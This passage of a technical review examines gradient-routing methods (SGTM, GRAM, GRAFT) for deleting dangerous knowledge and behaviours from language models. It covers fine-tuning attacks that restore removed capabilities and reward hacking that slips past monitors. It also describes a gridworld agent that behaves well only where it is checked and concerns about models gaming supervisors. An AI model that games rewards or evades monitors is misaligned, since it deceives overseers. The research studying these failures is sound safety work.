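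SGTM's model was also slightly worse at general subjects than the filtered models, and a weaker model may relearn forgotten material more slowly. To check this, the researchers used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. These checkpoints were about as good at general subjects as the finished SGTM model, or very slightly worse.

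Starting from these checkpoints, the weakly filtered model took about as many steps as SGTM to relearn biology. SGTM's earlier 25-step advantage over weak filtering may therefore have arisen because SGTM was a weaker model overall. SGTM's biology loss also stayed above strict filtering's for only about the first 100 steps, compared with 150 in the first comparison. SGTM's large advantage over RMU is much harder to explain by general weakness, because SGTM took seven times as many steps as RMU to relearn biology.

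SGTM looks weaker when judged by how its biology loss fell than by the total number of steps to recovery. In the matched comparison, SGTM's loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had erased some of the biology only superficially. The faster fall may also partly reflect SGTM's higher starting loss, which left more room for early improvement. Either way, the number of steps to full recovery is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who needs only part of a subject, because most of the useful knowledge might return early.

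### How large the attacks were

The tests differ greatly in how much text they used to bring the capability back:

| Test | Model size | Forget data for fine-tuning | Length of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 700 million | 2 documents | 20 steps |
| Stories about trees | 28 million | 64 stories | Up to 40 steps |
| Four story topics | 26 million | 128 sequences per topic | 75 steps |
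| Four dual-use subjects | 800 million | 512 sequences per subject, about 0.5 million tokens | Up to 200 passes, stopping early if progress ended |
| Wikipedia biology | 254 million | Up to 92 million tokens | Until the loss matched the baseline's |

GRAM resisted fine-tuning much better than MaxEnt in the test on dual-use subjects, but the attacker's sample was only about 1.3% of the training corpus's text on each subject. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary. They expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the capability even in a model trained on filtered data. They also fixed the learning rate at a quarter of its peak value in pretraining, whereas an attacker could try many settings and keep the best result.

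In practice, deletion can do no better here than filtering the training data. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were durable, but even after perfect deletion, an attacker with enough biology text, compute and skill could teach a model the subject again. How much protection deletion gives depends on how hard that text is to obtain, which none of these experiments measured.

All five tests also started from models that had only been through pretraining and, in some cases, a removal or repair step. Companies normally train a model further to follow instructions before releasing it. Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation in GRAM.

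### What a difference in loss means for a task

All these relearning results are based on prediction loss. Roland and colleagues point out that loss is usually a good predictor of task performance, but accept that it may give an incomplete picture.

A small rise in loss could greatly reduce a model's success on a task with many steps. Suppose a procedure requires ten correct choices in a row and a model makes each one with probability 0.9, so it completes the procedure about 35% of the time. If the loss on each choice rises by 0.18, the lasting rise in the virology experiment, the probability of each correct choice drops to about 0.75 and the model completes the procedure less than 6% of the time.

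The rise in loss could equally come from tokens that don't matter for the task. A model may be worse at predicting how a virologist would phrase a finding and still get the finding right. Similarly, when Salomone and colleagues deleted the code experts of Command A+, loss on programming problems rose but accuracy didn't change. A developer who wants to know whether a dangerous skill is gone therefore has to test the skill itself, before and after fine-tuning.

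### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Deletion removes the knowledge a model has stored, but the model can still use information in its prompt. Like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, it may still answer questions about a virology paper that a user pastes in. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have this weakness but did not test for it. They cite an argument by Shumailov and colleagues that the weakness affects knowledge-removal methods in general.

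Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and some technical skill, while anyone who can use the model can add text to a prompt. A model with a search tool might find the text itself. The user still needs a source that contains the missing knowledge, so deletion gives the most protection when that material is hard to find or when the user doesn't know what to look for. It gives less when the material is public but hard to understand, because language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

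How well an ablated model could use such a text remains uncertain. Someone with no training in biology can copy a sentence from a virology paper but may not notice that a step is missing or that two procedures are incompatible. A model without the background knowledge might fail in the same way, or it might work out the missing facts by reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving an ablated model and a filtered one the same documents and asking questions that require combining them with knowledge the documents do not contain.

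Reading from context also affects the loss measurements. The Wikipedia models processed up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so they could use the beginning of an article to predict the rest. A model that could not predict an enzyme's name at its first appearance can often copy it at the second. Average loss over an article therefore reflects both stored knowledge and the ability to use context, and may understate how much stored knowledge the deletion removed. Measuring loss only at the first appearance of each technical term would separate the two more clearly.

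## Whether localization holds as models grow, and what it costs

Most experiments so far used models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of gradient routing, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. They believe nobody had previously gone beyond 5 billion. Their method, GRAFT, adds removable adapters to a finished model.

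| Experiment | Parameters in the model | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, bilingual stories | 8–64 million | Whole model, from scratch |
| GRAM, stories | 26 million | Whole model, from scratch |
| Expand, Route, Ablate, stories | 28 million | Whole model, from scratch |
| SGTM, Wikipedia | 254 million | Whole model, from scratch |
| Routing of virology tokens | 700 million | Whole model, from scratch |
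| GRAM, real text | 50 million to 5 billion | Whole model, from scratch |
| GRAFT, reinforcement learning | 135 million and 8 billion | Adapters on a frozen model |
| GRAFT, supervised fine-tuning | 32 billion | Adapters on a frozen model |

The last two rows cover only fine-tuning, so they are not evidence about pretraining. The frozen model had already learned its subject knowledge, and deleting an adapter removes only what the adapter learned. An 8- or 32-billion-parameter model might still spread virology knowledge through all its layers if it learned the subject from scratch. REX, which Jin and colleagues applied to models of up to 35 billion parameters, also started from models that were already trained.

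### Leakage from 8 to 64 million parameters

Two studies pretrained models of different sizes with gradient routing. The SGTM study tested whether larger models are less affected by missing labels, and the GRAM study tested whether separation holds across sizes when every label is correct.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage, the share of unlabelled forget data that is in effect learned outside the designated parameters, in four models trained on English and Spanish stories. Larger models leaked less, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. At every size, the researchers designated 1 attention head and 64 MLP neurons per transformer block, so the designated share of the neurons fell as the models grew:

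| Model | Blocks | Designated share of MLP neurons | Designated parameters, approximately | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 6 | 12.5% | 0.11 million | 3,989 |
| 18 million | 6 | 6.3% | 0.25 million | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 8 | 4.2% | 0.54 million | 17,484 |
| 64 million | 12 | 3.1% | 1.18 million | 33,120 |

The fourth column is calculated from the models' published dimensions, leaving out biases. The number of designated neurons per block stayed the same, but the larger models had more blocks and more weights per neuron. The designated part therefore grew about elevenfold while the whole model grew eightfold, so these results don't show that a fixed number of parameters can hold a capability however large the model becomes.

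The researchers increased the data in step with model size, so the larger models also trained for longer, which may explain part of the trend. Absorption can't start until the designated parameters have learned something from labelled examples, and text that leaks during this early phase makes up a smaller share of a longer run. Training models of different sizes on the same amount of text would separate the effect of model size from that of longer training.

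Leakage is also a proportion, so a larger training corpus can offset a reduction in leakage. If a corpus contained a billion unlabelled tokens about virology, a leakage of 0.7% would have the same effect as training an ordinary model on 7 million of them. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They use this to argue against filtering, since a larger model would need a more accurate filter. But if a small, fixed amount of text can teach a dangerous skill, SGTM has the same problem unless leakage falls at least as fast as the amount of unlabelled text rises.

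Nobody has followed the trend with model size beyond 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes on Wikipedia to relate loss to compute, but all the SGTM models they trained on that data had 254 million parameters. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with missing labels at only one size, 400 million parameters.

### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

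Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, and 2 and 5 billion. They followed the Chinchilla rule, which says that training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The smallest model trained on 0.96 billion tokens of general text and the largest on 99.4 billion. At every size, text on the four dual-use subjects equaled 1% of the general text, and each module had about a tenth as many neurons as the core MLP.

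At each size, the researchers compared GRAM with an ordinary baseline, a set of LoRA adapters and one filtered model, which trained on general text and virology only. They tested GRAM and LoRA with the virology module or adapter attached and the other three removed. The results, measured by compute ratio (the fraction of the baseline's training at which it had the same loss), were as follows:

- On general text, all the methods stayed close to the baseline at every size.
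- On virology, which the models were supposed to keep, they also stayed close to the baseline, except for an unusually high GRAM score at 5 billion.
- On the forgotten subjects, the ratio fell as the models grew, so the models dropped further behind the baseline.
- After fine-tuning on the forgotten subjects, the ratio started well above its value before fine-tuning and moved towards it as the models grew.

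The ratio on forgotten subjects fell for filtering and LoRA as well as for GRAM, so gradient routing can't be the cause. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small baseline improves on a subject such as nuclear physics mainly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger baseline has already learned most of these features, so more of its further improvement comes from facts and terms specific to the subject, which the filtered model has little chance to learn. They did not test this explanation.

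Over a hundredfold increase in model size, GRAM's ratio on the forgotten subjects did not rise above the filtered model's, even though GRAM had trained on those subjects and the filtered model had not. This is evidence for gradient routing, because GRAM's ratio would have risen above the filtered model's if dual-use knowledge had spread increasingly into the core as models grew.

Even when the ratio falls with model size, "the bigger models are still better at the forgotten capabilities" in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a post about the work. If the 5-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 0.5 on a subject, it would match a baseline of its own size halfway through training. By a rough calculation, that baseline would by then have used about 5,000 times as much compute as the entire training of the smallest model. If a task becomes dangerous above some fixed level of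 skill, a large model could still pass that level after deletion, even though it is far behind its own baseline.

### Single runs and a changed procedure at the top

Roland and colleagues trained each model three times at sizes up to 800 million parameters, but only once at 2 and 5 billion, including the baselines. The results at these two sizes, which are the closest to commercial models, therefore have no error estimates. The agreement between GRAM, LoRA and filtering makes it less likely that the overall trend is due to chance, but small differences between the methods at these sizes mean little.

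The virology score at 5 billion parameters is high because the researchers sampled dual-use text more often than normal. They had started doing this at smaller sizes to make up for the gradient accumulation problem, and they kept doing it for the 5-billion-parameter model even though they had fixed the problem before training it. As a result, the virology module learned its subject better than they had intended. A dotted line on their chart leads to a lower value, which is their guess at what the score should have been.

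The fix also complicates comparisons below 5 billion parameters, where the baselines used the new accumulation procedure and every other method used the old one. In a single-run comparison at 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on all the data with the old procedure had a ratio of only 0.76 on the dual-use subjects. The same model trained with the new procedure has a ratio of 1 by definition. The smaller filtered and LoRA models may therefore look worse on virology than they should. Roland and colleagues found that the effect grows with the number of small batches added together, which is larger for bigger models.

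The results on forgotten subjects are probably more reliable. Changing the procedure at 200 million parameters barely affected GRAM's ratio on them and didn't affect LoRA's. But nobody has repeated the whole series with one procedure, which would be needed to compare the 5-billion-parameter model properly with the smaller ones.

### A fixed sample for relearning

The relearning results look encouraging partly because of how the researchers set up the test. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens per forgotten subject at every model size. But the training data on each subject grew with the model, from about 2.4 million tokens at the smallest size to about 250 million at the largest, so the attacker's sample shrank from about 22% of that amount to 0.2%.

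A sample this small would restore less of a large model's lost ability even if deletion worked equally well at every size. Roland and colleagues say they expected the result for this reason. In its post for general readers, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that attempts to bypass the protection become "relatively more difficult and expensive" with scale. The test doesn't establish this, because the researchers did not measure how much text or compute an attacker would need to fully recover the ability at each size.

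Half a million tokens is only about 50 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each, and someone trying to restore general knowledge of virology could easily find more. A fixed sample would be realistic if the dangerous text were scarce, because an attacker then couldn't collect more of it for a larger model. It would be more informative to repeat the attack at every model size with both a fixed sample and one that grows with the training data.

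### The distance to frontier models

Training a transformer takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For GRAM's largest run, including the dual-use text, this gives

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.004 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. Data filtering already has evidence from a larger scale. By the same formula, the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations each, nearly eight times as much.

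Frontier developers often keep their models' sizes and token counts secret, so this comparison uses a hypothetical model. A model that used 500 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about 15,000 times as many as GRAM's largest run. GRAM's series covers a factor of about 10,000 in compute, so applying the trend to such a model would mean extending it by slightly more than the whole observed range. The results at the top of that range also come from single runs.

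Training conditions would change as well. Companies often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. FlexOlmo's public model, for example, had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Roland and colleagues also made only one pass over each dataset. They warn that the results of GRAM, LoRA and filtering might differ from one another with several passes or a larger share of dual-use text.

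### What the separation costs in compute

Gradient routing makes a model slightly worse at general subjects than ordinary training with the same compute. For SGTM on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues give this penalty as 5% of the training compute in some places and 6% in others. They describe it as compute used by the masking operations, but they calculated it from the model's final loss after a fixed number of steps, so it reflects less efficient learning rather than time spent on masking.

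The penalty is larger when SGTM is compared with filtering. Both filtered models beat the unfiltered baseline on general subjects, by the equivalent of 10% and 15% more training compute, because removing articles freed training steps for other text. A company choosing SGTM over either filter would therefore have given up roughly 15% of its effective compute on general subjects. The difference should be smaller when the dangerous text is a tiny part of the corpus, since removing it frees very few training steps.

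A few per cent is a lot of compute at commercial scale. For the hypothetical frontier model above, 5% would be about 750 times the compute of GRAM's largest run. Nobody has measured whether SGTM's penalty rises or falls with model size. The penalty probably depends on how strictly the masks separate the data, since the looser SGTM configuration, with 256 designated neurons per block, did about 1% better than the baseline on general subjects before deletion.

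GRAM's penalty on general text may depend on the accumulation procedure. In the single-run comparison at 200 million parameters, its ratio was 0.94 with the old procedure and 0.99 with the new one, or penalties of about 6% and 1%. A batch that uses a module needs more computation than the same batch in the baseline, so in their main experiments Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training to match the baseline's total computation.

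### Extra parameters and fewer training runs

The modules also take up memory. Each one adds 10% to the parameters of the MLP layers, so all four add 40%. They total about 197 million parameters in the 800-million-parameter model, a quarter of the baseline's size, and 1.4 billion in the 5-billion-parameter model. A public version without any modules needs no more memory or computation than the baseline, but an approved user's version with all four attached would need roughly a quarter more computation for each token.

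Storage grows with the number of subjects. Twenty modules of this size would hold twice as many parameters as the core MLPs. GRAM used much smaller modules in the test with half the labels missing, but the researchers measured that model only with all its modules removed.

GRAM produced five versions of the 800-million-parameter model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. In the scaling series, the researchers trained only one filtered model per size, so they calculated the fivefold saving there by estimating the training the other filtered models would have needed. LoRA offers the same saving. A company that wants only one restricted model saves no runs with GRAM, because filtering also takes one run.

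### Engineering work and adoption

GRAM complicates the training program in ways the compute figures don't measure. The program has to treat each small batch according to its label and run several optimizers, and the developer has to choose more settings than in ordinary training. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and that frontier developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

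Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter run shows how this could go wrong. The extra sampling had been a reasonable correction at smaller sizes, but it became a mistake when another part of the program changed, and the virology module worked too well as a result. A similar mistake with the auxiliary spread could leave dangerous knowledge in the core. Developers can't afford to repeat a frontier run until the settings are right, so they would have to predict the settings from smaller models. Roland and colleagues already had to do this for the learning rate and batch size, which they tuned on models of up to 400 million parameters and extrapolated to 5 billion.

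Anthropic collaborated on the research and provided compute for the scaling experiments. In July 2026, it said it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. It also had not tested the method at frontier scale or in a production training pipeline.

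## From subject knowledge to behaviours and skills

Most of the experiments so far removed knowledge of a subject. A developer may also want to remove a behaviour, such as cheating on a task, or a skill, such as persuasion. These are harder to label because the topic of a text doesn't show whether they are present. Researchers have tried gradient routing on behaviour in a small computer game and in language model fine-tuning. Neither setting tests whether the method can remove a skill that a language model learned in pretraining.

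### An agent with two destinations

Cloud and colleagues ran the first of these tests with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid. Reaching either of two squares, Diamond or Ghost, ended the episode, and the researchers wanted the agent to go to Diamond. Each of these squares had a fixed probability of being labelled, and the training program could identify the agent's destination only if that square had a label. The agent could see which squares had labels.

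An agent in this position can learn to behave well only where someone is checking. Cloud and colleagues penalised one agent for reaching a labelled Ghost and rewarded it for reaching any other target. It learned to avoid labelled Ghosts and seek out nearby unlabelled ones. They argue that no reward function could have specified the right behaviour, because the reward could not depend on information that the training program lacked.

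For gradient routing, the researchers built a network with one expert for each destination and a gate that mixed the experts' outputs. When the agent reached a labelled square, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to use that expert alone. Episodes that ended on unlabelled squares updated the whole network. After training, they set the gate to use only the Diamond expert.

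With labels on 1% of squares, this agent reached Diamond often enough to beat both comparison methods. With 5%, it matched what those methods achieved with six times as many labels. Data filtering, one of the two, discarded every episode with an unlabelled destination and failed to learn the task however long it trained. A version that had every destination labelled but used equally few episodes eventually learned the task, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure. Presumably the filtered agent never learned what to do about unlabelled squares.

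The experiment separated two goals that required the same skill. Without its Ghost expert, the agent lost its tendency to go to one place but could still navigate the grid. Cloud and colleagues warn that the method needs the remaining expert to behave coherently by itself, which won't be true in general.

### Cheating that a monitor only partly catches

A similar problem arises when companies use reinforcement learning on language models after pretraining. A program scores the model's attempts at a task, and the model may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor, such as a keyword detector or another language model, can flag some of the cheating. But if the developer penalizes the flagged attempts, training favours the kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

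GRAFT, the method of Ward and colleagues, uses the monitor to decide which parameters to update, and leaves the reward for the task unchanged. The developer freezes a finished model and adds two equal groups of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to the MLP in every block. The forget adapter contains the designated parameters. Together, the adapters added about 0.7% more parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so they have no effect at first.

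| Training attempt | Active adapters | Retain adapter learns? | Forget adapter learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged | Both | No | Yes, with its gradient doubled |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Yes | No |

The anchor tasks resemble the main task but offer no way to cheat. The model trains on them with the forget adapter switched off, which is how the company will release it.

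An unflagged attempt updates both adapters, while a flagged one updates only the forget adapter. Doubling the gradient for flagged attempts therefore keeps the total pressure towards each behaviour equal. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating, and training would again favour the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues chose extra neurons over LoRA adapters, which had separated the behaviours less well in their tests. Two LoRA adapters add to the same weight matrix. If each could change the matrix freely, both would receive the same gradient from every unflagged attempt and learn the same things.

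### Correcting the optimizer and the average

The usual optimizer would undo part of this scheme. Adam and its variant AdamW set the size of each step by

$$\text{step} \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $m$ is a running average of a parameter's gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. Suppose that every attempt has a gradient of 1 on both adapters and that the monitor flags half of the attempts. The retain adapter's gradient then averages 0.5, and the forget adapter's averages 1.5. AdamW divides each by its own typical size, which makes both steps about 1. The masks would still control which attempts each adapter learned from, but the difference in learning speed would disappear.

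GRAFT computes $m$ from the masked gradients and $v$ from the gradients that the adapters would receive without masks or doubling. In the example, the unmasked gradient has size 1 for both adapters, so the steps are 0.5 and 1.5. They add up to 2, as in training without routing.

GRAFT's second correction is to leave flagged attempts out of the average reward used to judge attempts. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. Cheating usually earns a high reward, so it raises this average and makes honest attempts score lower. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each, an honest success earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts score +0.25 and −0.75, and on balance the retain adapter would learn to avoid honest attempts. Without the flagged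 attempts, the average is 0.5 and the honest attempts score +0.5 and −0.5.

### Arithmetic puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter model

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, solved arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program. The task allowed three kinds of cheating, and the monitor caught every instance of one kind and none of the other two. The base model was a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had first fine-tuned to cheat occasionally.

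| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without safeguards | Most |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, of a kind the monitor missed |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38%, of the flagged kind |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |
| Same adapters without routing, after deletion | About 22% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, so a developer who relied on the monitor might have thought the model was honest. GRAFT nearly eliminated all three kinds of cheating. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the base model's, matching the best alternatives.

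The last row of the table shows that deleting an adapter was not enough on its own to stop the cheating. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model solved the puzzles just as well but still cheated often after one adapter was deleted.

The explanation for GRAFT's success against unflagged cheating may not apply elsewhere. Ward and colleagues point out that the model was already earning high rewards by cheating in the flagged way, so it had little to gain from discovering another. The unflagged kinds never emerged in training, so the forget adapter did not have to absorb them. This can happen only when the model generates its own training examples. In pretraining, the corpus contains the unlabelled text whatever the model does.

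The researchers also tested the trained model on two other sets of programming problems that allowed cheating. On one, it cheated in 39.6% of attempts before the forget adapter was deleted and 9.9% after, compared with 11.5% for the base model. Most of this cheating was of a kind that had not been possible in the puzzles, so the adapter had learned something broader than the cheating it was trained on. But the effect depended on the format of the prompt. In four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the model cheated about as often as the base model even with the adapter attached, and deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

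Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, matched GRAFT in one setting, where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. It adds an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable and removes it afterwards.

### Six small tasks

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks, such as sorting numbers and answering questions about cities. Each task gave extra reward for an unwanted habit, and the monitor missed some forms of it. With penalties or filtering, the model still showed those forms at high rates. GRAFT led to less misbehaviour than any other method, and the model still improved at the tasks. It also did better than penalties when the monitor caught only a tenth of the instances it could recognize, though the model often performed worse on the task itself.

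These small tasks also exposed several weaknesses:

- In an addition task, the researchers swapped the forms of misbehaviour that the monitor could and could not detect. The model then misbehaved about 60% of the time after deletion, so what the forget adapter learned from one form did not always carry over to another.
- Without anchor training, performance fell almost to zero on two tasks. On the arithmetic puzzles, anchor training had made no significant difference.
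- In a harder version of the sorting task, the model cheated on every prompt. It then produced no honest attempts to learn from, and an ordinary penalty worked slightly better.

### A larger model and an instruction to cheat

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half of these records contained cheating. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating records and used this fifth to train only the forget adapter. The remaining data, 44% of which contained unlabelled cheating, trained both adapters, except for a random 1% that served as anchor data.

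They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that explicitly told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction to cheat, GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method cheated on less than about 5% of the tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT.

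With 99 tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Each method had only one training run. The labels were missing at random, which is easier to handle than the systematic gaps in the other experiments.

GRAFT also outperformed inoculation adapters, a method that trains one adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freezes it, and then trains a second adapter on the remaining data. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that these adapters suppress unwanted traits more strongly than prompts do, though the basic version preserves wanted traits less well than some other methods. Because GRAFT beat a frozen adapter, Ward and colleagues think that having the unwanted behaviour present during training does not fully explain GRAFT's success. Their evidence for absorption is weak, because gradient size did not clearly distinguish the two adapters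 in exploratory tests, although it had done so in the bilingual model of Shilov and colleagues.

The monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments followed simple rules. The researchers did not test a language model as a monitor, although a company might well use one. They also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

### A change in tendency

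Deleting an adapter removes only what that adapter learned, so the model keeps whatever it had learned about cheating before GRAFT. The deletion reduced cheating to roughly the base model's rate or slightly below on the puzzles and the two other problem sets.

With Qwen3-32B, the GRAFT model cheated less than the untrained one when told to cheat, which seems to contradict this. But the retain adapter may have learned to solve tasks honestly whatever the prompt requests. Training left the original parameters unchanged, so removing both adapters would restore a model that cheats on about 30% of tasks under the same instruction. Ward and colleagues describe the result as a change in propensity, and note that a model that ignores its instructions may be undesirable. They report no relearning test, so it is unknown how quickly fine-tuning would bring the cheating back.

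A company could still use this approach for a skill that a model gains mainly in later training. For example, if reinforcement learning made a model better at finding security flaws, an adapter might hold the improvement, and the company could leave the adapter out of the public version. That version would keep whatever skill the model had before. An adapter might also be too limited for some skills. Morrison and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics failed when they froze the shared layers, whereas GRAFT trained only a few added neurons per layer on a much narrower task.

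### Cybersecurity papers and cyberattacks

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. But for cybersecurity, they measured only how well their GRAM models predicted research papers. They did not test whether deleting the cybersecurity module made a model worse at breaking into a computer.

Predicting the text of a paper on network attacks takes only some of the same skills as carrying out an attack. The paper contains citations, statistics and standard academic phrases that an attacker doesn't need. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it fails, try something and learn from the error message. A model can learn much of this from ordinary programming and debugging, and GRAM's general data included a large collection of computer code. The multiple-choice questions that Jin and colleagues used to test REX don't directly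 measure these skills either.

A direct test would count how many practice systems with known flaws the model could break into, first with the module and then without it. The test would also need ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty. If the model got worse at both without the module, the deletion would have removed general programming ability. The small models used so far would probably fail such exercises even with every module attached, so the test needs a model that can already carry out the attacks.

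Labelling is also difficult because defenders and attackers need the same analysis of a security flaw, so a label based on the text alone can't separate the two uses. A developer could put all security skill in one module and give it only to approved users, but the public model would then be worse at writing secure code.

### Persuasion

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes persuasive skill from a language model by deleting designated parameters. The closest work, *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), tests whether existing unlearning methods can stop a model from reproducing a given narrative. It notes that unlearning benchmarks mostly cover knowledge that resembles facts or capabilities. It counts refusal to answer as a failure and checks whether the narrative stays suppressed in contexts beyond rewordings of the original prompts. Both checks would be useful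 in a test of persuasion, but a model that has lost one narrative could still argue skilfully for another.

Research has so far been better at adding persuasion skills to models than at removing them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to change a listener's beliefs, and even small models became much more persuasive. This suggests a weakness in relearning tests that use only text. An attacker needs documents about virology to restore a model's knowledge of it, but may be able to restore persuasion with only a simulated listener and a reward for changing the listener's beliefs. In that case, the scarcity of dangerous text would offer no protection.

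A developer who wanted to route persuasion would first have to decide what to label. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and respects the person's autonomy. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on facts outside the text. For example, a classifier that sees only a message saying that an offer ends tonight can't tell whether the claim is true, and so whether it is useful information or a pressure tactic.

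Existing data may not train a good classifier either. According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), earlier work on persuasion and manipulation used simulated or debate-style settings, while hidden manipulation is most likely to occur at scale in everyday conversation. A classifier trained on debates could consistently miss everyday manipulation, and absorption works worst when the missed examples differ from the labelled ones.

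Routing only the harmful examples might also fail because harmful and harmless persuasion have so much in common. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless persuasion made it attempt persuasion more often on most kinds of topic, including clearly harmful ones. The study measured attempts, not success. Still, if the two kinds of persuasion use the same features, harmless examples would keep teaching the surviving parameters what the developer wanted to delete. Routing both kinds would avoid this, but the model might then struggle to write a convincing job application or encourage someone to see a doctor.

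### Strategy and models of people

Strategic skill means planning against people or systems that respond, which includes working out what information and goals they have. None of the experiments on gradient routing or removable experts covers it. The gridworld agent chose between two destinations, but nothing in the grid reacted to its choice.

Finding forget data for strategy would be harder than for any subject considered so far. A corpus has identifiable papers on nuclear physics, but examples of strategy appear in novels, court cases, business news, football reports and family arguments. To predict what a character says next, a model often has to infer what that character believes about the others. Turner worries that this kind of learning could produce research assistants that can game their supervisors.

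Siddiqui and colleagues say that reliably tracing a capability to the parts of the training data that produced it is an open research problem. Cloud and colleagues likewise say that how to choose the data for a broad capability in practice remains an open question. The single-token labels in their language-model experiments would not work for deception, because deception has no vocabulary of its own. For example, "I never received your letter" is deceptive only if the speaker did receive it.

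A developer could have a language model label passages that require reasoning about other people's intentions. Even accurate labels might not help, because a passage about a negotiation also teaches grammar, facts about the industry and ordinary cause and effect. Strict routing would put all of this in the designated parameters, and the surviving parameters would have to learn it from other text. If the surviving parameters also learned from some of the labelled passages, as the core does in GRAM, they would learn part of the strategic skill too.

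Reinforcement learning may offer better labels, because a training run can contain separate games or negotiations that the developer knows are strategic. The developer can then route whole tasks. But this would again cover only the skill the model gained in that training.

### The entanglement argument

Even perfect labels would not help if the wanted and unwanted abilities rely on the same computation. Cloud and colleagues give the example of general biology texts, which teach much of what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon. A filter that removes only weapons material may leave the model knowing enough to be dangerous, while a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology.

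They suggest that gradient routing could isolate a smaller set of capabilities and delete only those. They claim that this plausibly gives developers a better trade-off, but accept in a footnote that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

Some evidence from subject knowledge supports this. On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology than either filter and preserved more medicine and chemistry than the strict one. The evidence for behaviour is mixed. GRAFT often performed worse than penalties on the intended task. Ward and colleagues suggest this may be partly because useful representations formed in the forget adapter and were removed with it.

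The trade-off is likely to be worse for persuasion and strategy. To explain a medical risk clearly, a model has to predict what the reader believes, which part will worry them and what would change their mind. Manipulating that reader requires the same predictions. If the two skills share nearly all of their computation, a developer could delete little without making the model worse at explaining.

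An online commenter on the work of Cloud and colleagues considered the approach valuable but was unsure whether methods of this kind could ever be less than ten times as expensive as ordinary training. The comment gives no calculation, and the measured overhead for subject knowledge is only a few per cent, but nobody has measured the overhead of isolating a broad skill.

Cloud and colleagues also propose using localization without deleting anything. If a capability depends on a known module, strong activity in that module could show that the model is using the capability, and the developer could then block the request or ask for authorization. This might suit entangled skills better than deletion, because the model would keep them for legitimate work. But it would work only for models the developer runs itself, and a module for strategy might be active in almost every conversation.

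### Working out what is missing

Another objection is that a capable model could rederive what a developer has deleted. Siddiqui and colleagues list this as a limit of data filtering, since a model may derive harmful information from harmless data.

In the online discussion of the work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, the reply to this objection was partly that prompts can be monitored. It was also that removal makes misuse more expensive, because the model may have to read millions of tokens of virology in its prompt to do what it could otherwise have done immediately.

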